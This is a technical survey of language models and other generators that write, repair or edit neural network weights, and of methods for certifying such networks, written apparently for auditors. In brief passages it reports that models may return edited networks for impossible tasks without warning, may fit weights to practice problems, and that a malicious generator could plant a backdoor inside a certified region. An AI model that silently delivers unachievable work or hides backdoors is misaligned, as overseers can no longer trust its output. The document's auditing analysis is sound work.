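*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains how the networks work. For Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball, Astra used only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Two track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Only 815 weights are nonzero. In effect, Astra designs a program and translates it into weights.

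*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports the scores over 1,000 games each. The comparison networks trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Game | Network written by Astra | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

The Breakout result is less impressive than it looks because the trained network was weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned PPO network that reached 679.3, though the scoring may have been different.

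Astra, which could use Python, wrote a network with 1.5 million weights to play Go on a 9×9 board. When Astra could not run the network while designing it, the network won 54–55% of games against each of two small trained networks. With 50 forward passes (trial runs of the network on inputs) during design, it won 81–84%. Against a trained network of the same size, it won 26–43% without forward passes and 70–79% with 50.

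Goworek and colleagues repeated the MinAtar experiments. Three requests for a Breakout network gave scores of 514, 550 and 307, so repeating a request can produce a network that scores little more than half as much. Networks requested for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on those versions. These results show that Astra was not recalling a stored network, and that its networks can fail completely when the input layout changes.

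The paper's most useful comparison for an auditor is between weights and ordinary code. The same models also wrote the strategy as a Python program. Astra's programs averaged 695.7 on Breakout and 127.0 on Asterix, while its networks averaged 456.9 and 66.2. The gap was much larger for models from July 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 580.2 with code and 30.9 with weights on Breakout, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 300.8 with code and 14.6 with weights on Asterix.

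Two language models also translated Astra's Breakout network back into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So when a language model delivers a network for a task with clear rules, the auditor should ask why the developer needs a network, since a program usually performs better and is easier to review. A network makes sense if it has to fit inside a larger network or if someone intends to train it further.

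The method does badly where networks are most useful, on tasks whose rules nobody can write down. Astra's classifiers for handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design gives 96.7%. Astra was not shown the images, so the comparison is uneven, but its classifiers would still be useless in practice.

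A language model can produce more weights than fit in a reply by writing a program that fills them in. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that turned statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into almost 8 GiB of tables, which made up over 97% of the finished model's stored data. Kim trained the remaining 103 million parameters by gradient descent. An auditor of such a model would need the program and the text as well as the weights.

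### Repairing existing networks

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to repair networks, including a controller for a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The controller failed in all 256 trials before the repair. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights without using any tools, and the repaired controller succeeded in all 1,024 test trials. If those trials are independent and typical of use, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about one repair, but we can learn little from it about how often such repairs work.

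The best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Astra had Python, practice problems and 50 forward passes. According to Maier, Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the output of two layers and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. Since 67% of answers finished and only 48% were right, at least 28% of the finished answers were still wrong.

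The edit removed an obstacle and did not teach the model any mathematics. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), an independent re-run of unedited Qwen scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. Changing a setting therefore works about as well as editing the weights, and it leaves any existing certificate for those weights intact. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

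Maier considers the repairs and game scores strong evidence in the post because they rest on many trials and anyone can check them against the complete logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Maier gives less weight to their results on reading networks, which rest on only a few cases, and to the passages that explain Astra's reasoning.

Even the strong results come from only one attempt at each game and each budget of forward passes. A larger budget did not reliably help Qwen. With 25 passes, it scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and it scored lower on following instructions than it did with 10 passes. No experiment compared the method with other ways of stopping the loops.

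Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a skilled human researcher could have made the same repair. Astra used a known technique. It compared texts that looped with texts that did not, found the weights that contributed most to the difference and reduced them. Goedecke likens the ability to editing compiled software, which is impressive but usually worse than changing the source and recompiling. According to Maier, the test cut off looping answers at 32,000 tokens. Goedecke mistakes this limit for the point at which Qwen started looping, but the error doesn't affect his main argument, which seems right. Using a known technique also helps with assurance, because another researcher can repeat the analysis.

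In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) objects that the original post combines two abilities, working from the numbers alone and working with code. An auditor should also keep them apart, because a generator that can run the network may have found its answer by trial and error, and may have fitted the weights to the practice problems. The auditor then needs to know which problems the generator saw in order to test the weights on different ones.

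### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests language models on 42 tasks, with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Each score, from 0 to 1, is based on how well the language model did the task and falls if the edit damages the network's other abilities. A 10% loss in those abilities cuts the score by 20%. Large edits and heavy computation can each lower the score by up to 10%.

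| Kind of task (number) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10) | 0.744 | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks (13) | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.492 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks (6) | 0.829 | 0.569 | 0.369 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
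| Compressing networks (8) | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.177 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol skipped four repair tasks, which concern reasoning loops like Qwen's, so its repair score covers only nine tasks. Four other models tried the skipped tasks, but only Opus and Sonnet scored above zero, Opus on three tasks and Sonnet on one. This suggests that the Qwen repair is hard to reproduce with other models, although Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra. Some of the low scores may also be due to very hard tasks, because the reference solution for half of the benchmark used access that the models did not have, such as gradient-based fitting.

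The scores for impossible edits matter most for certification. In some of these tasks, the model must unlock an ability that a network has but cannot use, as with Qwen. Others require knowledge that the network never learned, and the model should refuse them. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. The other two scored lower, but all the scores are lower bounds because runs that broke the rules or ended without a valid answer count as zero.

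A developer who asks for an impossible edit may get back an edited network with no warning. Getting a network back is no evidence that the edit was possible, so the check has to be able to reject every candidate.

### What to ask about each generator

If a task has clear rules but code is unsuitable, a network written by a language model is probably the easiest to inspect. Hypernetworks and generative models are better choices for tasks that people can show with examples but not define. Of these two, hypernetworks have the advantage that an auditor can regenerate their output. The table lists the main differences.

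| | Random or repeatable? | Size of output | Range of possible outputs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypernetwork** | Normally repeatable with the same generator version and descriptor | From small networks to adapters with millions of numbers | One network per descriptor; further training changes them all | Poor results on unfamiliar tasks; lower accuracy than a trained network |
| **Flow matching or diffusion** | Random; repeating it requires the recorded noise and settings | About 2,000 to 100 million weights | A continuous distribution, often concentrated near training networks or their averages | Inherited faults; blends of differently ordered networks; outdated running averages |
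| **Language model writing a network** | Varies between runs: 307 to 550 on Breakout | 20,486 weights in one reply; 1.5 million or more with code | Any weights that fit the architecture, usually a translated program | A mistaken plan; failure when the input layout changes; weak results on tasks without clear rules |
| **Language model editing a network** | Probably varies; Takehi and colleagues ran each budget once | 131,072 changed weights in Qwen | Any change within the permitted budget | Damage to other abilities; attempts at impossible edits; fitting to the practice problems |

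## Building the constraint into the generator

A developer can try to stop the generator from producing networks that break the requirement, rather than relying only on checks after generation. The methods differ greatly in what they guarantee. A penalty during training only makes violations less common, while an exact compiler determines the network's output for every permitted input.

### Penalising violations during training

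The easiest method is to add a penalty to the error that training minimises. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, did this for a generator that takes a trained network as input and outputs an edited version. They call it a metanetwork. It is meant for cases where a new regulation arrives after a network is already in use and nobody can retrain it, perhaps because the training data are private. To train the metanetwork, they minimise the average of

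d(f, f′) + λ·r(f′)

over a collection of networks. Here f is the original network and f′ the edited one, d measures how much their predictions differ, r measures how far f′ is from the requirement, and λ sets how much the requirement counts. They tried three requirements:

- **Data minimisation:** r is the number of input features the network still uses.
- **Fairness:** r is the largest gap between demographic groups in the rate of correct or false positives.
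- **Pruning:** r is the number of weights that remain.

Editing a network takes 0.03 seconds, compared with about 32 seconds for two conventional methods of data minimisation. At the same level of compliance, the edited networks generally stayed closer to the originals than networks produced by competing methods. All the networks were small and worked on tabular data, and each metanetwork can edit only networks trained for one particular task.

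Even if training works perfectly, the penalty doesn't guarantee that a particular edited network meets the requirement. Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 2, and the requirement is w ≤ 1. Let d be (w − 2)² and let r be the amount by which w exceeds 1. With λ = 1, d + λr is smallest at w = 1.5, because lowering w further would increase d by more than it reduces r. Setting λ = 2 brings w down to 1, but other networks may need a larger λ, and the developer has no general way of knowing how large.

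A low average penalty can also hide a few bad networks, as a high average accuracy can. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report averages over their test networks, so someone who receives one edited network still has to measure its gap. Data minimisation is easier to check. If every weight leading out of an input is exactly zero, that input cannot affect the output, and anyone can confirm this by reading the file. This proof depends only on the weights, so it holds with or without the penalty.

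Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, show that a network can satisfy a constraint on all or nearly all of the data and still violate it on nearby inputs. They trained ordinary networks with penalties for violations, then used a verifier to search for violations near each data point, changing each input by at most a tenth of its range. One task required networks to classify every Beatles song as rock or pop. The networks satisfied this constraint on 99.97% of the data, but the verifier found nearby violations for 29% or 42% of the songs, depending on the penalty. In a loan task, the networks satisfied the constraint on all the data, but the verifier found nearby violations for 0.2% of the applicants.

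### Correcting the weights with a solver

Goyal and colleagues propose a method that does give a guarantee. It uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Solving for all the weights at once is too hard, so DeepSaDe uses the solver only for the last layer:

1. Compute the range of each unit in the last hidden layer over all permitted inputs.
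2. Find output weights that obey the rule for every combination of values in those ranges and also fit the training examples well. The software first tries a few candidates suggested by gradient descent and calls the solver if they all fail.
3. Save the network if it is the best so far, update the earlier layers by gradient descent, and repeat.

The software saves the network before the update in step 3 because the update changes the ranges. If a rule depends on an input, such as a loan applicant's salary, the network copies that input directly to the last layer so that the solver can use it.

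The running example computes y = h1 + h2 and must keep y ≤ 1.6. Each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so for non-negative output weights v1 and v2 the rule becomes v1 + v2 ≤ 1.6. The current weights, 1 and 1, fail this test. The closest pair that passes is 0.8 and 0.8, which lowers every positive output by a fifth. This correction is unnecessary because the original network already keeps y ≤ 1.6, as a later section proves. The original weights fail the test because it uses a separate range for each unit, even though both units depend on the same inputs.

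DeepSaDe guarantees that the network follows the rule for every input within stated limits. By default, these are the lowest and highest values in the training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover a loan applicant whose income is higher than anyone's in the data. Goyal and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on the loan and music tasks. But on a task that required reading four handwritten digits whose sum had to exceed 10, DeepSaDe got all four right in 6.6% of cases, against 23.9% for an unconstrained network. Training took 10 to 500 times as long as with the alternatives, and a model of household spending took more than a day.

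A robot's controller needs a correction that covers a whole sequence of actions. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) divides the robot's possible positions and headings into cells, and the possible linear controllers into groups. For each cell and group, it uses a model of the robot to compute everywhere the robot could be one step later. For each cell, it then rules out any group that could take the robot into an obstacle, or into a cell from which no group is safe.

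They then train a small ReLU network for each safe cell. The network is linear within each of several regions, so it acts as a different linear controller in each. To bring all of these controllers into a permitted group, they adjust the output weights by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear conditions, which computers solve efficiently) that keeps the change in the network's output small.

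A robot that starts in a safe cell will never hit an obstacle, provided it behaves as the model predicts. The projection does not guarantee that the robot will reach its goal, so that needs a separate check. Sun and Shoukry also trained ordinary networks of three sizes on the same data and, for each network, found starting points from which the robot collided. Their method needs much more computation for complicated robots because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, from 69 for two dimensions to 17,664 for ten.

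In later work, they came close to generating a network from a task descriptor. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, train a library of corrected networks before anyone has specified the task. When the task arrives, as a map, a formal goal and a model of the robot, software chooses which network to use in each cell at each step. It also computes a probability of success, V, on the grid of cells. The true probability P satisfies

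|P − V| ≤ H·Z·Δ,

where H is the number of time steps, Z is the number of states needed to track progress towards the goal, and Δ is an error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer. With H = 20, Z = 3 and Δ = 0.001, for example, a computed probability of 0.97 guarantees at least 0.91. Each new task therefore comes with its own bound, although the bound still depends on the model of the robot.

In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) correct the training data instead of the weights. In their small example, the output must not be positive when the input is 0 or less, but the network gives 10 for an input of −3. A solver finds this violation, and a second calculation finds the nearest permitted output, 0. The software adds the pair (−3, 0) and similar points to the data, retrains the network from scratch, and repeats these steps until the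 solver proves no violation exists.

They applied this method to a household robot that rates how appropriate different actions are. One rule required mopping to have the lowest rating when a child is within 0.6 metres. All 15 combinations of network shape and training speed passed after 16 to 65 rounds, with little loss of accuracy. A second rule, which compared two situations, took between 2 and 136 rounds. In the worst case, the process ran for over 14 hours and the network's error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. The final network is proven to follow the rule for all permitted inputs, but nobody can predict how many rounds the process will take.

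Last-layer correction would suit a weight generator better. A hypernetwork could supply the hidden layers, and a solver could then set the output weights. If the solver found no permitted weights, the system would refuse the request. Every network it delivered would obey the rule, and an auditor would have to trust the solver but not the hypernetwork. The solver would have to run again for each network. The next section covers a method that avoids this by projecting onto a region of weights certified in advance.

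### Weights that cannot break the rule

A generator can also output free numbers u, which fixed code turns into a network that obeys the rule whatever u is. The simplest case is a limit on the output. If f is any generated network, then

1.6 − relu(1.6 − f(x))

equals f(x) when f(x) is below 1.6 and equals 1.6 otherwise. This clamp guarantees the limit for every input and every f, and it leaves the running example unchanged, whereas the last-layer correction lowered its outputs by a fifth. It can hide a fault, though, because a network that should answer 0.3 and computes 50 will output 1.6.

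Limiting how quickly the output can change, the Lipschitz condition, takes more work. Suppose that no input changes by more than ε. A weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ then changes by at most (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)·ε, and a ReLU never increases a difference. Consider a network with one hidden layer. If the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit add up to at most s₁, and those into the output to at most s₂, the output changes by at most s₁·s₂·ε. The fixed code can enforce both limits by setting

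wᵢ = s·uᵢ / max(s, |u₁| + … + |uₙ|)

for each unit, with s equal to s₁ or s₂. If the free numbers are within the limit, they become the weights unchanged. Otherwise the formula scales them down until they meet it.

This constraint reduces accuracy, partly because its bound is loose. The bound assumes that the worst cases in both layers happen together. In the running example, the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit sum to 2, as do those of the weights into the output. This gives a bound of 4ε, although the output never changes by more than 2ε. To guarantee 2ε with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the code would halve the output weights, even though the original network already met that limit. At the input (0.9, 0.3), this would lower the output from 0.8 to 0.4.

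Even with a tighter bound, the limit L can force errors. If two inputs differ by r and their correct outputs differ by D, any function that meets the limit must be wrong by at least (D − L·r)/2 on one of them. For example, if L is 0.5 per day, an invoice classifier that should output 0 on day 30 and 1 on day 31 will be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of those days. A developer should therefore impose a limit only if the correct outputs also meet it.

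This approach guarantees the constraint for every output of the generator. An auditor checks the fixed code and the derivation once, allowing a small margin for rounding. The guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on what the hypernetwork has learned.

The drawback is that someone has to invent a construction for each type of rule. Goyal and colleagues point out that most existing constructions cover only specific types, such as monotonicity. Making every weight positive, for example by setting w = eᵘ, ensures that a ReLU network's output never falls when an input rises. But it also prevents the output from levelling off after a rise, so the network would poorly model a drug whose effect reaches a maximum.

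### Compiling a rule into weights

When the whole task is an explicit rule, software can translate the rule into weights. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, traces this idea to the 1990s, when researchers turned logical rules and simple automata into networks. Tracr, a more recent example, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An exact compiler guarantees the network's behaviour on every permitted input, provided the rule is right.

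The threshold test from the opening section, relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c), is enough to compile a simple business rule. Suppose a company sends a reminder when an invoice is at least 31 days old and for at least 5,000 yen. With d for the age in days and a for the amount, the first layer has four units:

p1 = relu(d − 30)
p2 = relu(d − 31)
q1 = relu(a − 4999)
q2 = relu(a − 5000)

The output is relu(p1 − p2 + q1 − q2 − 1).

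| Days | Yen | p1 − p2 | q1 − q2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5,000 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 90,000 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 85,001 − 85,000 = 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 2,000 | 15 − 14 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 80,000 | 15 − 14 = 1 | 75,001 − 75,000 = 1 | 1 |

For whole numbers, each difference is either 0 or 1, so these four rows cover every combination and amount to a proof. The network has 17 weights, four of them zero, and a reader can find both thresholds in them.

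One of the proof's two conditions is that the inputs are whole numbers. ReLU networks are continuous, so their output has to pass through the values between 0 and 1, and an invoice aged 30.5 days would produce 0.5.

The arithmetic must also be exact. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but skip some above that. For an invoice of 33,554,432 yen, q1 should be 33,549,433. The computer rounds it to 33,549,432, which is also the value of q2, so the amount test gives 0 instead of 1. The company might then never chase one of its largest debts. The specification should limit the amount, or the developer should use more precise numbers.

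### What language models write

A language model that writes weights also starts from rules, but without a compiler's guarantee. In November 2026, Lehmann tested this approach on 20 games, all unpublished so that the models could not recall known strategies. Each model received a game's source code without the test levels. It then wrote the weights of a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, designed its own network and wrote the weights, or wrote a Python program. The table gives the share of test episodes solved after up to three rounds of feedback.

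| Model | Fixed network | Own network | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

The networks that the models designed themselves were mostly programs in network form. Across these four models, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Many of the weights implemented "and" and "not", much as in the invoice example. Without feedback, a model's network solved at least half of a game's episodes only if the same model's program did too. Lehmann's rules forbade the models to fit or search for weights, which favours this kind of network. But transformers that a language model wrote for language tasks in another project were similar, with 99% of their parameters at zero.

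Such weights are in some respects easier to audit than trained ones. A typical network had about 30,000 parameters, of which only roughly 2,000 were nonzero and needed explaining, and the models had to describe what each part did. Lehmann tested these descriptions on five successful networks by predicting the effect of disabling a part and then disabling it. Of 17 predictions, 14 were correct. In one case, disabling the part that a model had described as tracing connected areas of the screen reduced success from 97% to zero. These results are good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but three wrong predictions out of 17 are too many for an auditor to accept a description without testing it.

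The weights are also fragile. In 18 of the fixed networks, random noise of one ten-millionth of the typical weight size reduced average success from 51% to 31%, largely because weights that had been exactly zero no longer were. Using a faster, less precise multiplication method changed the decisions of 11 out of 60 networks. A certificate for such a network must therefore specify the arithmetic as well as the weights, and compressing the file would void it. When Lehmann asked for sturdier weights, Astra and Sol wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise and lost only 3 and 8 percentage points of success. Developers should make this request routinely.

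It is also possible to train a hypernetwork to produce readable weights. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, added a penalty for complexity and had their hypernetwork generate networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They expected it to use the identity |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), which takes two units per input. It sometimes did, but more often it used

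|x₁| + … + |xₙ| = 2(relu(x₁) + … + relu(xₙ)) − (x₁ + … + xₙ),

which needs only one unit per input and one more for the final sum. For the inputs 3 and −2, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A third method approximated the answer with randomly oriented units.

Liao and colleagues could work out all three methods from drawings of the networks. A network trained in the usual way was more accurate but much harder to read. The generated networks almost always implemented the more economical formula imperfectly, so recognising a network's method does not prove its answers are right.

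### Why not keep the rule as code?

A developer could instead run an explicit rule as ordinary code, which did better than written weights on Breakout and Asterix. Programs also did better than networks in Lehmann's results, solving 91% of episodes against 79%, even when restricted to much the same kinds of computation. On an ordinary processor, a network took about 36 milliseconds per move, while a Python program took 0.8 milliseconds.

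On this evidence, the possibility of further training is not a good reason to prefer a network either. Standard reinforcement learning had reduced the fixed networks' success from 51% to 4% by the first saved checkpoint. When Lehmann kept Astra's designs but trained the weights from scratch, the networks solved only 1% of episodes. The reinforcement learning result comes mainly from three or four games that reward only complete success, so results might differ on a task with more gradual feedback.

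The invoice rule on its own should stay as a line of code, but a compiled rule is more useful as part of a larger network. In Sun and Shoukry's robot controller, a layer with fixed weights tests which cell the robot is in and switches on the network trained for that cell. People can write down a cell's boundaries but may not be able to write down good steering for it. Putting both parts in one network lets a verifier analyse them together. Auditors can also use compiled networks to test their tools, because they know exactly which rule a tool should find.

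## Certifying a whole region of weights in advance

A developer can do the proof once for a whole set of weights, called a certified weight region, and then force every output of the generator into that set. The developer then doesn't have to run a solver on every generated network. This approach comes close to certifying the generator itself, because the proof covers networks that the generator has not yet produced.

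### A region for the running example

The network in the running example computes y = v1·h1 + v2·h2, where both output weights are 1, and must keep y ≤ 1.6. Suppose a generator instead supplies v1 and v2, each anywhere within 1 ± d. The task is to find a d for which every such network meets the requirement.

Each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the simplest bound is y ≤ 2(1 + d), which is too high even when d is 0. Splitting the inputs into two halves gives a better one. When x2 is at most 0.5, h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) is at most 0.5. When x2 is at least 0.5, h1 = relu(x1 − x2) is at most 0.5. In both halves h1 + h2 is at most 1.5, so

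y ≤ 1.5(1 + d).

This stays within 1.6 if d ≤ 1/15, or about 0.067. One short calculation has certified infinitely many networks.

The exact limit is much higher. When both hidden units are positive, they add up to 2x1 − 1, and otherwise at most one is positive, so h1 + h2 never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds for every d up to 0.6. The split bound is lower because it still gives each unit its own range. This over-approximation makes the region nine times too narrow for each weight.

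### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call their regions locally invariant domains. They start from a network with weights θ that already works. Let φ be a score for which lower is better, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let δ be the highest acceptable average. A connected set T that contains θ is a locally invariant domain if

E[φ(θ′)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

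where the average runs over the data distribution. The set containing only θ qualifies but leaves no room for change, so they look for the largest T they can find.

Searching over every possible shape is intractable. In practice they use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. To test a box, they run the network on each example with ranges in place of weights. If a weight lies within m ± r and the value it multiplies lies within v ± s, the product lies within

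mv ± (|m|s + r|v| + rs).

The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run. It gives a range for the score of each class, and the software then assumes the worst case. If the correct class scores between 2.0 and 3.0 and no other class can exceed 1.8, every network in the box classifies the example correctly. If another class can reach 2.2, the example counts as wrong, even if no single network in the box misclassifies it.

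To enlarge the box, they use primal-dual optimisation, which maximises

size of T + λ·(δ − worst-case average of φ).

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the requirement. The software alternates between adjusting the box to increase this total and adjusting λ, which it raises when the box breaks the requirement and lowers when the box more than meets it. (The paper's printed update formulas have both signs reversed.) Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which changes smoothly. A final check then computes the worst-case accuracy itself, and an auditor can repeat this check without trusting the search.

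The biggest box is not always the most useful, because late in the search the software mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly matter and left almost no room to change the ones that matter most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and later choose the one that best suits the new task.

The proof covers every set of weights in the box, but the average over the data is estimated from a sample, so it needs a margin of error. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N examples and confidence 1 − β. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 1.5 percentage points, so a worst-case accuracy of 90% on the sample guarantees at least 88.5%. The margin holds for all networks in the box at once, because each example's worst case is taken over the whole box. The examples must have played no part in choosing the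 box. The paper calls for held-out data, but its pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute the box, so an auditor should insist on a fresh sample.

### Projecting an output onto the region

Projection onto a box moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. Suppose the certified limits in the running example are 0.934 and 1.066, and the generator outputs v1 = 1.3 and v2 = 0.98. Projection changes v1 to 1.066 and leaves v2 unchanged. The original pair also met the requirement, since both weights were below 1.6. Over-approximation therefore caused an unnecessary change.

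The guarantee does not depend on how the weights arose, because the proof covers every θ′ in T. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition of a safe update requires the bound to hold for any new training data, including data an attacker chose. The same reasoning applies to weights from a hypernetwork, a diffusion model or a language model. An auditor has to check the region once, then check that each delivered weight lies within its two limits.

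A malicious generator therefore cannot push average accuracy below the certified level. It could still plant a backdoor, because a backdoor need not lower average accuracy. The region also does not guarantee that the projected network will do the new job well.

A developer with several requirements can compute a box for each and use the region where all the boxes overlap, which may be small or empty.

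### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed limits on every layer for networks no larger than two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. The largest network learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. Computing a region took about 13 seconds, and a complete run on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

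The restriction can be severe. In the hardest setting, the network had to tell all the digits apart without being told which pair an image came from. With a region computed only from the first pair, it reached 20% accuracy on the second. Holding the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair constant raised this to 39%. Using a small sample of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free raised it to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. This suggests that whoever computes a region for a generator should know what kinds of network the region will have to contain.

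In the experiments with larger models, the certified region covered only a classifier on top of each model. For CIFAR-10 images, the classifier sat on top of a fixed ResNet18. For language models, it was a single linear layer that sorted the models' text embeddings, for example into hateful and harmless posts. Updates to this layer kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original data, and in most cases they lost little or no accuracy on the new data. But a linear layer is the easiest case, because each class has its own weights and the worst case for any one example can be computed exactly. The guarantee is loose only because it allows a different worst network for each example. We can therefore conclude little from these results about certifying changes inside a language model.

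*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same technique to networks that choose actions. The method needs a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. It lists every state where some action is unsafe and requires the network to choose a safe action in each one. Because the list is complete, the guarantee is a proof rather than an estimate from a sample.

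To make the requirement smooth enough for the search, the method uses the total probability that the network gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions, a total above m/(1 + m) guarantees that the most probable action is safe, because at least one safe action must then have a probability above 1/(1 + m), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the total must exceed 75%. The test is stricter than necessary. For example, a network that gives 25% to the only safe action and 18.75% to each of four unsafe ones chooses the safe action but fails the test.

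They tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes, and in Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units for Frozen Lake and 256 for Poisoned Apple. Each network learned one layout and then adapted to another. The table shows averages over ten runs for SafeAdapt, ordinary retraining and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights.

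| Game and method | Old layout: critical states handled safely | Old layout: safe episodes | Old layout: reward | New layout: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
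| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt lost no reward on the new layouts here, but on a larger 8×8 lake it scored 0.88 on the new layout, while the other methods scored 1.00. In Poisoned Apple, its reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 before adaptation to 0.91 after. The specification covered only poisoned apples, so the region preserved the agent's avoidance of them but not its ability to find good ones.

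### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, and draws its weights from these distributions when it runs. It is therefore a simple random weight generator. The distributions are usually normal, so there is always some chance of drawing extreme weights that make the network behave unsafely.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, solve this by computing a box around the average weights, proving that every network in the box is safe, and rejecting any weights drawn from outside it. They use a constraint solver instead of propagating ranges. A hidden ReLU unit's output v is never negative, so a weight between m − ε and m + ε contributes between (m − ε)v and (m + ε)v. Both limits are linear in v, so the solver doesn't have to multiply two unknowns.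 The constraints are also exact, so a solver would find the true limit of 0.6 in the running example.

Their networks control moving systems, and the proof covers unlimited time. It relies on a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave under any weights in the box. A second neural network learns this set. The solver looks for errors in the learned set, and the software retrains the second network on each error until none remain.

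The experiments covered an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with only two or three state variables. When every layer except the first had random weights, the certified boxes reached two standard deviations from the average in all three tasks. When the first layer was random too, they reached between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations.

A normally distributed weight lies within two standard deviations of its average about 95% of the time, but 100 independent weights all do so less than 1% of the time. Rejecting a whole network whenever any weight falls outside the box would therefore discard nearly every draw. The weights in Bayesian networks like these are independent, so software can redraw only the ones outside the box. In a diffusion model's output, the weights depend on one another and replacing one at random could ruin the network, so projection is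 more practical.

### Interval "hyper-networks"

In research on privacy, "hyper-network" has another meaning. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a network whose weights are intervals. Such a network represents many ordinary networks at once but does not generate weights.

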